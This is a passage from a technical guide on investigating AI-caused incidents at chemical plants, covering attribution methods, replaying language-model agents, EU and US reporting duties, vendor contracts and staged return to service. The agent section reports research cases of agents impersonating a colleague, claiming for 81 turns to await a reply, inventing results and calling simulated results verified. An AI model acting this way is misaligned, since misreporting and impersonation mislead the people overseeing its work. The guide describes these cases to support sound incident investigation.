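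Volvo and Uber then ran simulations to test what might have prevented the crash. Volvo tried 20 variations of the woman's movement with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated a later version of its own software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Both companies had an interest in the results, and Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors. But in a physical test by Thatcham Research in the UK, a standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably.

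Much of the report is about missing safeguards, which investigators would have missed if they had stopped at the classification errors. Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the two systems. Uber had suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. It had also reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed videos of operators at work.

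### What feature attribution can and cannot show

Feature-attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs, which seems to give investigators the answer they want. For the optimiser, such a method might show that feed flow added 25 °C to a setpoint and jacket temperature added 1 °C.

Shapley values, a common version, come from game theory. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when each one joins. For feed flow *F* and jacket temperature *J*, the credit for *J* is:

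½[*v*(*J*) − *v*(none)] + ½[*v*(*F*,*J*) − *v*(*F*)]

Here *v* is the expected output that the method calculates from only the inputs in brackets. The result depends on how the method fills in the other inputs.

Take a simplified optimiser that ignores the jacket temperature completely. It raises the setpoint by 4 °C for each standard deviation that the feed flow is above average. In normal operation the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose both are one standard deviation above average, so the setpoint is 4 °C higher than usual:

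| How the method fills in a missing input | Credit for feed flow | Credit for jacket temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the known input | 4.0 °C | 0 °C |
| With the value that usually accompanies the known input | 2.2 °C | 1.8 °C |

In the bottom row, the method uses the jacket temperature alone to predict a setpoint 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 °C above average, and it credits half of that, 1.8 °C, to the jacket. This gives 45% of the credit to a thermometer that the optimiser doesn't use, and a technician might waste a day checking it.

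Filling in values independently avoids this error but creates another by testing the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a high feed flow with an average jacket temperature. A learned model may give strange outputs for these combinations, and those outputs affect the credit.

Feedback makes attribution even harder. The optimiser raises the jacket setpoint, the jacket warms, and its temperature becomes an input to the next decision. Ten minutes into the fault, an attribution could correctly show that jacket temperature had a large effect on the latest output, but the jacket is hot because of the optimiser's earlier outputs. It is therefore better to examine the first wrong output than the most harmful one.

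Time series also multiply the number of inputs. If the optimiser used the last ten readings from each of its three instruments, it would have 30 inputs and more than a billion possible combinations of them. Practical tools sample the combinations or take shortcuts. The credit for one faulty meter may also be spread across its ten readings. Investigators can treat all the readings from one instrument as a single input, which leaves eight combinations.

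CISA and its partners call it "an open question" whether tools for explaining AI would be adequate for OT. A plant can test an explanation method on its own model before relying on it. Engineers could simulate 300 incidents, each with a fault in one of the optimiser's three instruments (100 per instrument), and count how often the method ranks the faulty instrument first. Guessing would be right about 100 times. The simulations should include faults that develop slowly, and the temperatures should respond to the optimiser's changes, because a test on isolated readings would leave out this feedback.

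Input substitution is more direct than attribution, but it needs an independent measurement for each input. If a model has hundreds of inputs, attribution could help investigators choose which to check first. Attribution shouldn't be the only evidence for the cause.

### Investigating a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model is harder to replay than the optimiser because its output is usually partly random, so one replay proves little. If an agent sends a harmful command in 5% of runs from the same starting point, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the command won't appear in any of 20 replays. Investigators would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fixed random seed can help where the software supports one.

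Many plants would use a model that runs on a provider's servers, so they would have no model file to copy or hash. The provider may update or withdraw the model before the investigation starts. The plant should record the exact version name and settings with each request, and ask the provider how long that version will remain available. It should also save the complete text that the agent received, including instructions and retrieved documents, so that investigators can at least read it even if they can't run the model again.

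The log also needs every tool call (each request from the agent to other software) and its reply. During replay, the recorded replies or a simulator should replace the real tools. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. At a plant, the agent might open a valve a second time.

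The reason an agent gives for an action may not be the cause. For example, if an agent writes that it raised a setpoint because the humidity was high, investigators can replay the decision many times with normal humidity. If the agent raises the setpoint just as often, its explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Wang and colleagues studied where errors begin in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it became visible was another 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, a mistake at about step 9 would surface more than 30 steps later. A log covering only the last few minutes before an alarm could easily omit the original mistake.

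One run they describe, which is not among the 95, shows how this happens. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Among the 95 failures, the most common origin was a wrong decision despite adequate information (42%), followed by an invented fact or result (26%). The runs usually contained evidence of the mistake:

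| Finding | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem | 29 |
| A response completely removed the error | 0 |

In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the contrary evidence but continued anyway. One checker noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief that had led to the problem, so it came back in another form. An investigator should therefore look for the first false belief in the log as well as the command that caused the damage.

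These figures need some caution because a language model, Claude, labelled the runs, and Wang and colleagues did not have people check its labels. For 88 of the runs, they could compare its answers with earlier human labels of the decisive mistake. The model and human labels were within one step of each other in 59% of these cases, although they measure slightly different things. All the tasks were question answering or programming in isolated environments, so the percentages may not apply to agents that run equipment.

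Another of their findings came from a text search of the original logs and doesn't depend on the labelling. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The dataset's human labellers blamed another agent in 21 of those 25 runs, usually the one that browsed the web. The same confusion could arise at a plant if a gateway sends a default setpoint when an agent fails to respond. The log should therefore record which software produced each command, as well as which account sent it.

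## Reporting the incident to regulators and working with the vendor

Finding out why the optimiser overheated the reactor may take weeks, but some reports to the authorities are due within hours. One event can trigger several reporting deadlines, because AI, cybersecurity and process-safety laws define an incident differently. A plant that rules out a cyberattack and assumes it has nothing to report could miss a deadline under another law.

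### Which laws need an attacker

| Law | What counts | Covers a model that failed unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to serious harm | Yes |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | An event that compromises data, or services that computer networks provide | Probably |
| CIRCIA, the US cyber-reporting law | An event that jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority" | No |
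| US Chemical Safety Board rule | A release into the air that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage | Yes |
| US process-safety rule | An event that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release | Yes |

NIS2 is the hardest to apply. Its definition of an incident covers events that compromise the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. A server crash clearly makes the optimiser's service unavailable, but if the optimiser calculates a bad setpoint and the network delivers it unaltered, a lawyer could argue that nothing was compromised. However, a company's first warning under the directive has to state whether it suspects a malicious act, which would make little sense if only attacks counted. A plant should therefore assume that a severe stoppage caused by its own model is reportable.

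### The AI Act's deadlines

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text of the reporting duty, gives the system's provider 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement, which harms people in several EU countries. Within these limits, the provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The first report may be incomplete.

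The two-day reporting limit applies only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples such as contaminated water and a substation that would take years to replace. A power cut that ends the same afternoon would not qualify. Under the draft, an initial report should still be submitted within two days if nobody yet knows whether the damage is permanent.

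The draft may narrow the two-day limit further, so that it rarely applies in the sectors where it seems most useful. Under Article 73, a provider of an Annex III system that already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law must report only fundamental-rights incidents. In the draft, the European Commission applies this exception to whole sectors, including water, gas and electricity, because NIS2 and a related directive cover them. But those directives bind the utility, and the provider is often a software vendor with no such duty.

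### Whether the optimiser is covered

Article 73 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including managing water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, doesn't include chemical production among the infrastructure sectors it describes.

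The reactor is more likely to come under the rules for products. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as pressure equipment and EU law requires a third-party assessment of that product before sale. The reactor vessel may well need that assessment. It is less clear whether an optimiser is a safety component, since its job is to run the process efficiently.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the difference with household gas appliances. A system that optimises combustion is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, but one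 that only schedules the heating is not.

The optimiser resembles the combustion system, but the reactor's owner could argue that an independent trip prevents the danger. The draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm, which supports the owner's argument, but it also counts a system that causes a product to enter an unsafe state. McCann FitzGerald report that the draft's Annex III examples exclude a predictive-maintenance tool for gas pipelines where existing safety systems still work independently. However, that tool only makes predictions, while the optimiser writes setpoints. Until the Commission settles the point, a plant would be prudent to plan as if the optimiser were covered.

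The Omnibus removed AI in machinery, such as a factory robot, from the direct scope of Article 73. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Whether the 2026 delay postpones reporting

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, technical requirements and main duties of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of products.

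Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement doesn't mention. On a literal reading, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date.

In practice, Article 73 applies to almost no systems yet, because the rules that make a system high-risk are among the postponed sections. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that enter service before those rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. An incident involving an optimiser already running in a private chemical plant therefore does not require an Article 73 report today, and may never require one if the optimiser's design does not change significantly.

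*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two postponed dates as the dates for the reporting duty itself. That is the sensible practical reading, although the Omnibus does not state it explicitly.

### Who reports, and what they must leave alone

The provider is the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is the one that uses it. When a plant buys an optimiser, the vendor is the provider and the plant is the deployer. A plant that builds its own optimiser is both provider and deployer.

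A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to inform the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. A plant could be unprepared for this if it has neither the model file nor anyone who understands the model.

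After reporting, the provider has to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft's examples of alterations include software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and edited logs. A well-meaning vendor could easily breach this rule by installing an update overnight to correct the fault.

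Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system, but this rule should never delay containment. Switching the reactor to its PID fallback leaves the optimiser's file and settings unchanged. If the provider does need to alter the system, Article 73 doesn't require it to wait for the authorities' permission after informing them.

### The NIS2 stages

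NIS2 lists chemical manufacturing among its critical sectors, so it generally covers medium-sized and large chemical companies. It requires a report if an incident is significant, for example because it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption. The company then sends:

1. an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident;
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware;
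3. a final report within a month of the notification.

In August 2026, changes to NIS2 were still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### The American rules

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires a company to report a covered incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. This duty depends on a final rule. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and in 2025 moved its target for the final version to May 2026. A plant should check whether the final rule has been issued and when it takes effect, because its wording may differ from the proposal.

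The proposal covers serious effects on the safety of operational systems, which would seem to include an overheating reactor, but only if the event counts as a cyber incident. As with NIST's definition, the words "without lawful authority" exclude a mistake by the optimiser itself. If staff later find that an intruder used the optimiser's account, the 72-hour reporting period would start when they reasonably believe this happened.

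Process-safety rules depend on the physical outcome instead. As they stood in 2025:

- The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, required a report within eight hours of an accidental release that caused a death, a hospital admission or at least $1 million in property damage.
- The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required a report within eight hours of a work-related death and within 24 hours of a hospital admission.
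- OSHA's process-safety standard required plants with large quantities of certain hazardous chemicals to investigate any event that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. The investigation had to start within 48 hours, and the plant had to keep its report for five years.

In its 2025 budget request, the administration proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, so each plant should confirm the current contacts and deadlines when it writes its plan.

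### Two versions of the reactor incident

Suppose identical reactors run in the EU and the US, and investigators have ruled out an intruder. In one version of the incident, staff switch to the fallback at minute 14, the contents peak at 91 °C and the plant loses a batch. In the other, nobody responds to the alerts and the trip acts at minute 30, but heat from the reaction keeps raising the pressure. A relief valve releases toxic vapour and one worker spends the night in hospital.

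| Duty | Fallback works | Trip acts and vapour escapes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, optimiser in service today | None | None |
| AI Act, new high-risk optimiser after August 2028 | Probably none | Plant tells vendor within 24 hours under the draft, and vendor reports within 15 days if the harm is serious |
| NIS2 | Probably none | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month, if the disruption is severe |
| CIRCIA | None | None |
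| Chemical Safety Board | None | 8 hours |
| OSHA injury report | None | 24 hours |
| US process-safety investigation, if the standard covers the reactor | Start within 48 hours if a catastrophic release was reasonably possible | Start within 48 hours if the release was, or could have become, catastrophic |

The release may also require an immediate call to the US National Response Center, depending on the substance and quantity. In the EU, a site covered by the Seveso directive on major accidents must inform its authority as soon as practicable if the release counts as a major accident. Both reports are due long before anyone can tell whether the optimiser was responsible.

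The AI Act entry for the lost batch is qualified with "probably" because of the Commission's draft test for serious property damage. The criteria are whether the property can still serve its purpose and whether the loss exceeds 5% of the purchase price. A ruined batch could count as serious damage on both. Under the draft, the scale of the harm must also be considered, which should normally exclude a single batch, but the final guidance ought to make that clear.

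The remaining safeguards determine whether the successful fallback calls for a process-safety investigation. The contents stayed 4 °C below the setpoint of a working trip, so a catastrophic release may not have been a reasonable possibility. If staff then discover that the trip would have failed, the incident would call for an investigation. Investigating within 48 hours takes little effort and means staff don't have to decide this in a hurry.

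In the successful case, probably no authority hears about the event at all, even with every law in force.

The first report of a more serious incident should contain what staff know, such as the times, temperatures, injuries and model version, and list the cause as under investigation. An early guess of "operator error" or "AI failure" is hard to withdraw, and the vendor, the insurer and the operator's lawyer will read the report.

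### What the vendor contract should secure

Suppose the vapour escapes at 18:00 on a Friday and the vendor's office opens 62 hours later, at 08:00 on Monday. By then the NIS2 early warning is overdue, the fuller notification is due in 10 hours, and under the Commission's draft the plant would have taken on the vendor's reporting duties on Saturday evening. A support contract with a two-day response time would be too slow in this case.

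The contract for the optimiser could include these terms:

- **Contact:** an engineer who knows the model answers within one hour, at any time, and a named deputy covers absences.
- **Version:** the vendor identifies the exact model file and settings in use within four hours and keeps every version it has supplied for five years.
- **Logs:** the plant receives its own copy of the replay record as the model runs, in a format that it can read without the vendor's software.
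- **Updates:** the vendor gives 14 days' notice of any change, including changes to a hosted model, and makes none during an investigation without the plant's written agreement.
- **Warnings:** each side tells the other within 24 hours about a fault that could affect safety, and the vendor warns every customer using the affected version.

The numbers are illustrative, but each should be shorter than the legal deadline that depends on it. An urgent security update may need an exception to the 14 days. The plant could then run on its fallback until it has checked the new version.

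Vendors may most resist a contract term that requires them to warn other customers, since a warning publicises a defect. It is also the one term that a plant can't replace with its own work, because the plant doesn't know who else uses version 4.2. In the flow-meter incident, the wrong range setting was specific to one plant, but the optimiser's jump to 110 °C on an unfamiliar flow reading could happen to any customer. The contract can let the vendor share those technical facts without naming the plant.

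Vendors may also want the power to withdraw a faulty model remotely. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early incident-response framework, advises developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep enough control over access to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, and to agree on such steps with downstream users in advance. At a plant, a sudden withdrawal itself disturbs the process, so the contract should require the vendor to call the control room first. The DCS should start the fallback if the model disappears anyway.

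### When the vendor holds the evidence and may be liable

The AI Act requires the provider to investigate its own product, which is reasonable because the provider understands the model best. But the provider may also have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to prefer some explanations over others.

In the flow-meter incident, the vendor could blame the plant for leaving the old range in the DCS. The plant could reply that a sound optimiser would have rejected a flow so far outside its training data. Both would be right, and how they split the bill might depend on the log of the optimiser's output before limits were applied. If only the vendor has that log, the plant can't check the vendor's account.

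The same dispute could affect whether anyone reports the incident. The European Commission's draft excludes harm due to "unexpected errors by the system-users", and a vendor could argue that the range setting was such an error. The better argument is that a vendor should expect this error, because people routinely replace meters and sometimes set them up wrongly. If the plant disagrees with the vendor's account, it should send the authority its own.

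Keeping a separate copy of the logs solves much of the problem. The model file is harder to obtain, because the vendor may have a legitimate reason to withhold it as a trade secret. One solution is for the vendor to deposit each version with an independent third party, along with a hash that both companies have recorded. After an incident, an expert whom both sides accept can replay the model there and share the results with them without giving the plant the file.

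The plant also has interests to protect, especially if its technician made the mistake or its managers postponed a fallback test. Investigators should therefore treat its DCS logs and maintenance records the same way as the vendor's evidence. They can still use the vendor's analysis, as the NTSB used Uber's playback, provided they can check it against an independent record, such as the trip sensor or tank level readings.

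## Returning the model to service

The reactor may run on its PID fallback for weeks while investigators, regulators and the vendor investigate the cause. Each week, the plant loses some of the savings that justified the optimiser, so managers will soon want to turn it back on. Staff have to deal with the reactor and its product before deciding whether to return the model to service.

### Checking the reactor and its product

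Even a successful switch strains the equipment. In the flow-meter incident, the jacket setpoint fell by 28 °C at once, so technicians should look for loosened gaskets and solids on the vessel wall. After an oscillation, they should also check the hot-fluid valve for wear. If the trip activated, they should confirm that it did so at 95 °C.

Product made during the disruption should stay in quarantine until the laboratory has tested it. The quarantine has to continue after the temperature recovers, because some overheated material is still in the vessel. In a well-stirred vessel, the share of old material left after *t* hours is

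*f* = e^(−*t*/τ)

where τ is the average time that material spends inside. If the vessel holds 20 cubic metres and the feed flows at 10 cubic metres an hour, τ is two hours, and *f* falls below 1% after 9.2 hours. If the contents were back at 80 °C by 11:00, the quarantine would run from 10:01, when the setpoint first went wrong, until about 20:12. For a slow drift, it should start from the last sample that passed.

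The fallback also has to work well, or managers may rush to bring back a doubtful optimiser just to escape it. A plant might require the PID controller to run for 72 hours, including at least one change of feed flow, while keeping the contents within 0.6 °C of the target and the valve well away from its limits. If the controller can't do that, engineers should retune it before they work on the model.

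### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | Problem with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| An update introduced the fault, and the plant has not changed | Roll back to the earlier version | Retraining takes longer and may keep the error |
| An input was wrong | Repair the input, and reject readings outside the training range | Rollback leaves the bad input in place |
| The plant has changed for good, for example with a new feedstock | Retrain on data from the changed plant | An earlier version may fit even less well |
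| Nobody knows the cause, or the model isn't worth the cost of checking | Stay on deterministic control | The fault could return at any time |

The flow-meter incident needs the input repair, since version 4.1 asked for 110 °C too.

A simplified optimiser shows how rollback can do harm. Suppose each version learned a normal jacket setpoint from its training data and lowers it by 2 °C for every 1 °C that the contents are above target. Engineers fitted version 4.1 to a clean jacket, with a normal setpoint of 85 °C, and version 4.2 to a fouled one, with 90 °C. The contents then settle at these temperatures:

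| | Clean jacket | Fouled jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.1 | 80.0 °C | 78.3 °C |
| Version 4.2 | 81.7 °C | 80.0 °C |

If the jacket is still fouled, rolling back to 4.1 leaves the contents 1.7 °C too cold, which could spoil the product without setting off the high-temperature alarm. But if maintenance staff have just cleaned the jacket, 4.1 is the better version, even though no update caused the problem. Engineers should choose the version that fits the plant's current condition. They also need the preprocessing code and settings that ran with that version, because an old version may produce wrong outputs if someone has since rescaled one of its inputs.

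Staying on the PID controller permanently is a reasonable choice. If the optimiser saves $200 a day and returning it to service safely costs $40,000, the plant needs 200 trouble-free days to break even. An unexplained fault strengthens the case for waiting. CISA and its partners list longer recovery times among the effects of models that are hard to explain.

### How incident data can spoil retraining

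The incident leaves different kinds of errors in the records. If the flow meter's range error had gone unnoticed for months, a model retrained mostly on those months would treat a reading of 14 as normal. Once a technician corrected the range, the reading would fall to 10, and the model would cut the heat as if the feed had dropped by 29%.

Deleting the whole incident from the retraining data is a poor solution. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) trained a controller to balance a simulated inverted pendulum and compared two ways of handling actions from which the fallback controller might not be able to recover. One method substituted the fallback's action and trained on that. The other trained on the bad action itself, with a large penalty. In 1,000 test runs, controllers trained on the substitutes chose such an action every time, after about 15 of the 500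 steps on average. Those trained with penalties never did. Both learning algorithms tested gave the same result, and random safe substitutes worked no better than the fallback's actions.

Results from one simulated pendulum are weak evidence about a chemical plant, but the explanation probably applies there too. If the training data never mark a harmful setpoint as harmful, nothing in them teaches the model to avoid it.

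For the flow-meter incident, the labels could be:

| Record | Problem | Use in retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flow reading, from 09:58 until the range is corrected | 40% too high | Replace it with the flow calculated from the tank level, or exclude it |
| Optimiser's setpoints, 10:01 to 10:14 | Harmful | Keep them as penalised examples |
| PID controller's setpoints, from 10:14 | They show the fallback's choices | Use them to learn how the reactor responds |

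Engineers should make these corrections only in a copy.

Phan and colleagues avoided training on the fallback's actions because the model might learn to imitate the fallback and lose its advantage. A follow-up, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), trains on both the fallback's actions and the model's bad action, which is penalised. In both papers, retraining was more stable when it started with the original training samples and replaced them gradually. A plant should therefore keep its old training data as well as its old models.

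A higher score after retraining isn't enough to show that a model is ready to return to service. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) cautions that a better reinforcement learning score doesn't ensure that a controller is safe or robust on a chemical process.

### Six stages back to full authority

Each stage gives the model a little more influence over the reactor. The thresholds here are invented:

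| Stage | Pass condition | Step back if |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the incident | At 10:01, the repaired optimiser asks for a jacket within 2 °C of 85 °C | It asks for more. Reopen the diagnosis |
| Varied simulation | The contents stay below 88 °C in 3,000 runs | Any run fails. Repair the model and use 3,000 new runs |
| Shadow mode, 30 days | An engineer can explain every gap of more than 3 °C from the PID controller's setpoint | It proposes more heat for hot contents without a good reason. Return to simulation |
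| Advice to operators, 30 days | Operators accept 90% of the recommendations and record why they refuse the rest | They refuse one as unsafe. Return to shadow mode |
| Control within 5 °C of the normal jacket setpoint, 60 days | The optimiser causes no switch to the fallback | It causes one. Stay on the fallback and start again with replay |
| Full authority | A review every six months finds no unexplained alerts | An alert points to the optimiser. Switch to the fallback, and restart within narrow limits only after finding the cause |

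The model has to pass the replay at 10:01, before the old setpoints had affected the temperatures. The simulated runs then vary the size of the meter error, the scale in the jacket, the feed temperature and the vessel's delay. Engineers should keep some of these runs out of the training data. Otherwise the model may pass only because it was trained on the same cases.

For a language-model agent, Vyas and colleagues recommend replaying a set of recorded fault scenarios after every update. The update passes or fails based on whether a validator accepts the agent's proposed action, not on how closely the text matches the old output. They also advise keeping the format of the agent's output fixed, because an update is more likely to break the format than the reasoning.

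During the advice stage, the model needs to issue setpoints less often than in normal operation. At one setpoint a minute, an operator would have to judge 1,440 recommendations a day. One every 15 minutes is manageable, but the operator is then testing a slower controller than the one that will eventually run.

### What thirty clean days can show

If the optimiser fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, the chance of no failures in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). Setting this to 5% gives λ*n* ≈ 3, so after *n* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* per hour.

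| Clean running time | Failure rates it rules out |
|---|---|
| 30 days (720 hours) | More than one per 240 hours |
| 35 days (840 hours), the length of the first direct-control run at Yokkaichi | More than one per 280 hours |
| 250 days (6,000 hours) | More than one per 2,000 hours |
| Four years (35,040 hours) | More than one per 11,680 hours |

A month without a failure is compatible with a rate of about one failure every ten days. A model that fails once per 2,000 hours has a 70% chance of running for a month without failing. If the model fails once during a longer trial of *n* hours, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and showing that the rate is below one per 2,000 hours takes about 395 days instead of 250.

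The four-year line matches the period for which ENEOS Materials reports no model-related problems at Yokkaichi. However, the calculation assumes that a single version runs continuously, and strictly, the count of hours restarts with every new version. Yokogawa has described at least one replacement, so the full four years can't be counted toward one version.

The assumption of a constant fault rate is also doubtful. If the fault is caused by a rare feedstock that arrives at random about four times a year, a 30-day trial has a 72% chance of missing that feedstock.

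Few plants will wait 250 days at each stage, and time in shadow mode can't make up the missing hours because the process never reacts to the model. Suppose a retrained optimiser adds 1 °C to the current jacket setpoint every minute that the contents are too cold, and the vessel takes ten minutes to respond. In shadow mode, the optimiser's setpoint is only ever 1 °C above the current one, which looks harmless in the log, because the PID controller's setpoint is the one in use. If the optimiser were in control, it would add 10 °C before the first increase had any effect, and the contents would overshoot.

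Simulation does include this feedback. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant can simulate 6,000 hours of operation in six hours, and 3,000 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 under the simulated conditions. That result may not hold if conditions in the plant differ.

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences matter. Their method tests a learned controller in simulation, mostly under conditions close to failure, and then approves it, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a PID controller or MPC runs the process. A controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions in an agreed mixture of normal and difficult operation. In simulations of a paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman plant, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing approval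 method. Without the option to abstain, the figure rose to 16.4%. This result supports letting engineers answer "not sure" at any stage.

When real conditions differed from the agreed ones by 10%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2%. With a 30% difference, it was 19.4%, or 9.2% if the method was repeatedly recalibrated. Jang and colleagues say their guarantees hold only relative to the simulator, and they advise adding shadow mode.

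Their guarantee also assumes that the controller under test resembles those used for calibration, and they list selection bias as one way to break that assumption. Engineers introduce this bias when they repair a model after an incident and choose it because it passes the incident replay. The percentages are useful as a warning about simulators, but a plant shouldn't treat 4.4% as its own risk.

Narrow limits reduce the cost of each failure. Thirty days without a failure don't rule out three in the next 30. If the model has full authority, each could trip the reactor and cost $50,000, for a total of $150,000. With narrow limits and a clean jacket, the contents stay well below the trip point. If each failure then spoils $2,000 of product, the total is $6,000.

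Some of this protection should remain after the model regains full authority. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that evidence gathered at design time cannot guarantee that a learned system will meet only anticipated situations, and recommends a runtime monitor with a verified fallback. On the reactor, that means keeping the automatic switch and the input checks permanently.

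### Neural Simplex and automatic handback

In the original Simplex architecture, the advanced controller stayed off after a switch until someone re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues' neural Simplex repairs the learned controller and returns it to service automatically. While the fallback runs the process, the learned controller continues in shadow mode. At each step, a simulator calculates what the learned controller's action would have done, and a training program penalises the action if it would have triggered the switch.

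The handback rule simulates the learned controller and the process together for a fixed period, and returns control to the learned controller if the monitor would not have to intervene in that time. A simpler version returns control once the process is far enough from the switching boundary. Neither rule affects the safety guarantee, because the monitor can always take control away again.

In the main test, a simulated rover had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The learned controller triggered the switch in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the controller on its own from 1,000 starting points:

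| | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that would trigger the switch | 100 | 79 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 970 |
| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 22 |

Another three million samples of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, presumably because the updates came from situations where the controller had trouble. But after 20,000 updates, more runs timed out than before, so a partly retrained model may be worse in some respects. In a second test, on a simulated artificial pancreas, a deliberately undertrained controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

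These tests were all simulations. The method also needs a certified fallback, an accurate simulator and complete knowledge of the state of the process. The number of updates is also a problem on the reactor, where 71,000 updates at one a minute would take 49 days on the fallback.

The handback rule could also return control to a faulty optimiser. In the example fault, the automatic switch acts after 20 minutes, at 90 °C. A ten-minute simulation would end at 85 °C, before the switch acted, so the rule would allow the handback. A 30-minute simulation would reveal the fault, provided the simulator reproduced the wrong flow reading. If the simulator gave the optimiser the correct flow, a simulation of any length would miss the fault. Phan and colleagues found that the exact simulation length made little difference in their tests, but it matters for a slow process.

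Requiring a minimum time between switches would slow the resulting cycle but not end it, so the overheating would still recur. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a band between the conditions for switching one way and switching back can guarantee such a minimum.

Later work concentrates on the fallback. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, point out that neural Simplex assumes a safe fallback, which is a poor assumption if the fallback's physical model is wrong. Their fallback updates its physical model from the latest sensor data whenever it takes over. *Real-DRL* also stores the fallback's data separately from the learned controller's, and trains on more of the fallback's data as the system gets closer to its safety limits. An earlier design, *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), also used the fallback to correct unsafe learning.

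In a simulated comparison of the methods, a four-legged robot had to cross rough ground with unexpected ice. The robot with neural Simplex hit an obstacle. The one with Real-DRL finished the course in 45 seconds, while the updated fallback alone took 56 seconds and used about 23% more energy. In this test, the better fallback provided the safety and learning added speed. This result supports measuring the reactor's response and retuning its PID controller before spending money on retraining.

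Jäger and colleagues use several certified fallbacks and choose among them based on current conditions. Their system kept a robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and choosing a controller took at most 4.13 milliseconds. The reactor could have one PID tuning for a clean jacket and another for a fouled one, each with its own switching temperature.

For a plant, I would use the penalised examples and the simulated handback test, but not learning during live operation. A model that changes every minute has no fixed file to replay, and no single version runs long enough to accumulate clean hours. Engineers can instead retrain a copy offline and send it through the six stages.

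### Management of change

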